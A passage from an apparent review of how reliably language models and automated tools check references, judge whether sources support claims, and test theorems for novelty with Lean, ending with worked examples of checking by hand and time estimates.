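| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 36% |

The same checker can therefore be useful on a chatbot's reference list and nearly useless on a finished paper.

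Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more bad references, but it tended to flag a paper if even one database didn't list it, although every database has gaps. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second check found that 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated were real. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a paper as missing only if several databases lack it. They got their best results with a rule-based program that passed only its undecided cases to a model. This combination caught 99% of the bad references and flagged 4% of the good ones. They treat the result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

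Swapped author lists and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors for nearly every model to catch. Most models also wrongly flagged papers published after their training ended, and GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose to 76% on these. Models can also be too strict about versions. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a model and a person agreed on 80% of the details they checked, and the model tended to mark a preprint's DOI as wrong when the record listed the journal's DOI.

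### Can a model judge whether a source supports a claim?

Models can detect many unsupported claims, but they also reject good citations. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on 624 pairs of a claim and a web page. They had planted errors in the claims, so the sources supported only 18% of them. A judge that rejected everything would have been right 82% of the time. The team therefore used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

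κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A judge that rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The eight models scored between 0.58 and 0.70. The most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the test was too small to show that any model was better than the others.

The models detected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the most obvious ones. One planted claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The models mainly erred by rejecting claims that the source supported, which they did 18% to 47% of the time. Leung and colleagues adapted their method from Onweller and colleagues, whose low support rates could partly reflect the same strictness.

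Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found the opposite fault. Fifteen researchers judged whether the sources fully supported each of 80 claims from AI reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them in only 69% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements, Gemini accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Correcting for an AI judge's bias requires first testing that judge on similar material.

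More recent models still do poorly on subtle errors. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations. The models were given the relevant passage with each citation and labelled the citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were at least 0.92 for claims with no support in the passage, but only 0.28 to 0.53 for overgeneralisation and 0.19 to 0.43 for partly supported claims. Some of these low scores may reflect errors that the models noticed but gave the wrong label.

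The published accuracy for simply telling correct citations from incorrect ones is 95% to 98%. But the models' F1 scores for the "correct" label, 0.78 to 0.86, imply an accuracy of about 80% to 91%, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The researchers also wrote most of the errors themselves, and naturally occurring errors could be harder to detect.

Goo and colleagues set a checker to catch 90% of unsupported citations in a test where the wrong passages were fairly easy to recognise. At the same setting, it caught only 37% in a harder test, where the passages were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that this harder kind of error was the most common one in their test of research agents.

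Asking a tool for the exact sentence it relies on seems to help. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a model compared 70 medical claims with word-for-word quotations, and each pair of judges agreed on 89% to 91% of the claims. But a genuine quotation can still mislead. Liu and colleagues mention a study that counted how many focus groups researchers had used in 220 papers. About half of 205 later articles that cited it treated such figures as recommendations, though it made none. Someone would have to read about the study's purpose to notice the mistake.

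### Can Lean show that a theorem is new?

Lean can sometimes show that a theorem is not new, but it can't show that one is. In July 2026, Porto proposed a novelty check that starts by having a language model translate a theorem into Lean. The program then works through these steps:

1. It tries six automatic proof methods, for 10 to 30 seconds each. If one succeeds, it labels the theorem trivial.
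2. It searches Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, and asks Lean whether a theorem in the library proves the statement directly.
3. If Mathlib has no match, it searches TheoremSearch and Matlas, and a language model compares the results with the theorem.
4. If Mathlib does have a match, it compares the two proofs.

If Lean proves the statement directly from a theorem in Mathlib, that is strong evidence of a match, because Lean has checked the logic. The test for trivial theorems gave the expected answer for all 22 sample theorems that had a clear one.

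A theorem's absence from Mathlib is weak evidence that it is new, because people have translated only part of published mathematics into Lean. A result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928 would be mistaken for new if nobody had added it. Mathlib also leaves out many statements that are too easy to be worth including. The ordinary-language search is meant to find what Mathlib lacks, but TheoremSearch and Matlas also have large gaps in coverage.

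Lean can also accept a wrong translation, because it checks that a statement makes sense, not that it matches what the author meant. In one case, the model defined "congruent number" in a way that made every number congruent, and Lean accepted it. In another, the model translated only one direction of an "if and only if" theorem. Porto read seven translations that Lean had accepted and found only four faithful. Someone who knows both the theorem and Lean has to compare the translation with the original.

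To compare proofs, the program lists the earlier results that each one uses, leaving out basic ones. If the lists are A and B, the distance between the proofs is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where the fraction is the number of results on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, a distance of 0.72, and Porto counts anything above 0.5 as a different proof. But Euclid's and Euler's quite different proofs that there are infinitely many primes came out at exactly 0.5, so they would count as the same proof. Both translations simply cited the library's own theorem, which left only two results to compare, one of them shared. Porto tried this step only on five sample pairs, not on real papers.

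Lean may be more useful once a search has found a candidate theorem. If someone faithfully translates the old theorem and the new claim into Lean, it can check a proof that the first implies the second, which would show that the old theorem covers the claim.

### Is a second model a second opinion?

A second model is usually a weak check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

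The effect on a literature search could be large. Suppose two tools each miss a share m of earlier works, and their misses have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 40%, both tools miss 16% of the earlier work if their misses are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If misses in literature search were equally correlated, both tools would miss about 34%, so the second search would add very little. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for literature search.

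Tools from different companies may also share an index. Four of the five reference checkers in the trial on 104 references search Semantic Scholar, so if it lacks a paper, all four can raise the same false alarm. A second search gives more independent evidence if it uses different sources, such as a library catalogue or a colleague, as well as different words.

A second model can still help by suggesting candidates. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though a vote often failed to select that answer. A person searching the literature can open every paper that any tool suggests, so combining the tools' lists makes more sense than taking a vote. Disagreement between checkers over whether a source supports a claim is also a good reason to read the source. Goo and colleagues found that when one checker flagged a citation, another accepted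 it 60% to 80% of the time.

### A theorem and an attribution, checked by hand

Suppose a tool reports that "Pommerenke (1961) proved that the set where |f(z)| ≤ 1 always casts a shadow longer than 2 in every direction". The article exists, and the publisher's page rules out a mix-up with his 1959 article. But the claim is false, because if f(z) = z, the set is a disc of radius 1, whose shadow has length exactly 2. Pommerenke's comment is about one particular set, and the tool wrongly applied it to every set.

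The reader also has to confirm that the article requires f to have leading coefficient 1. Without this condition, f(z) = z/10 would give a disc of radius 10 and a shadow of length 20, so the result would be trivial. The condition may be pages away from the comment, so a model that receives only the passage can't check it.

Suppose a tool reports that "Russell (1948) used a stopped clock to show that justified true belief is not knowledge". *Human Knowledge* exists and contains the clock example. A model that compares the claim with the passage might well accept it, because the example would support that conclusion. But Russell's own conclusion was about true belief, not justified true belief, and this is clear only from the surrounding argument.

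These are rough estimates of the time each check would take, assuming the reader has both texts to hand:

| Check | Pommerenke | Russell | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the work | 1 minute | 1 minute | Anyone |
| Compare the details | 2 minutes | 5 minutes, as page numbers vary by edition | Anyone |
| Find and read the passage | 15–30 minutes | 15–30 minutes | Someone trained in the subject |
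| Read the definitions or the surrounding argument | 30–60 minutes | 1–2 hours | Someone trained in the subject |
| Decide whether it anticipates a new claim | 10 minutes | An hour or more | A specialist for Russell, often not for Pommerenke |
| Search again in other words | 1 hour | 1–2 hours | A specialist |

Little data is available to test these estimates. The experts who worked with Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three AI reports, but that didn't include reading the cited papers in full.

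A specialist needs to repeat the search because the claim may not contain the right search terms. A mathematician who knows this area would try "lemniscate" and "capacity", and a philosopher would look for Russell's example in discussions of true belief as well as justification. A model can also suggest search terms, but only a specialist is likely to notice which ones are missing.
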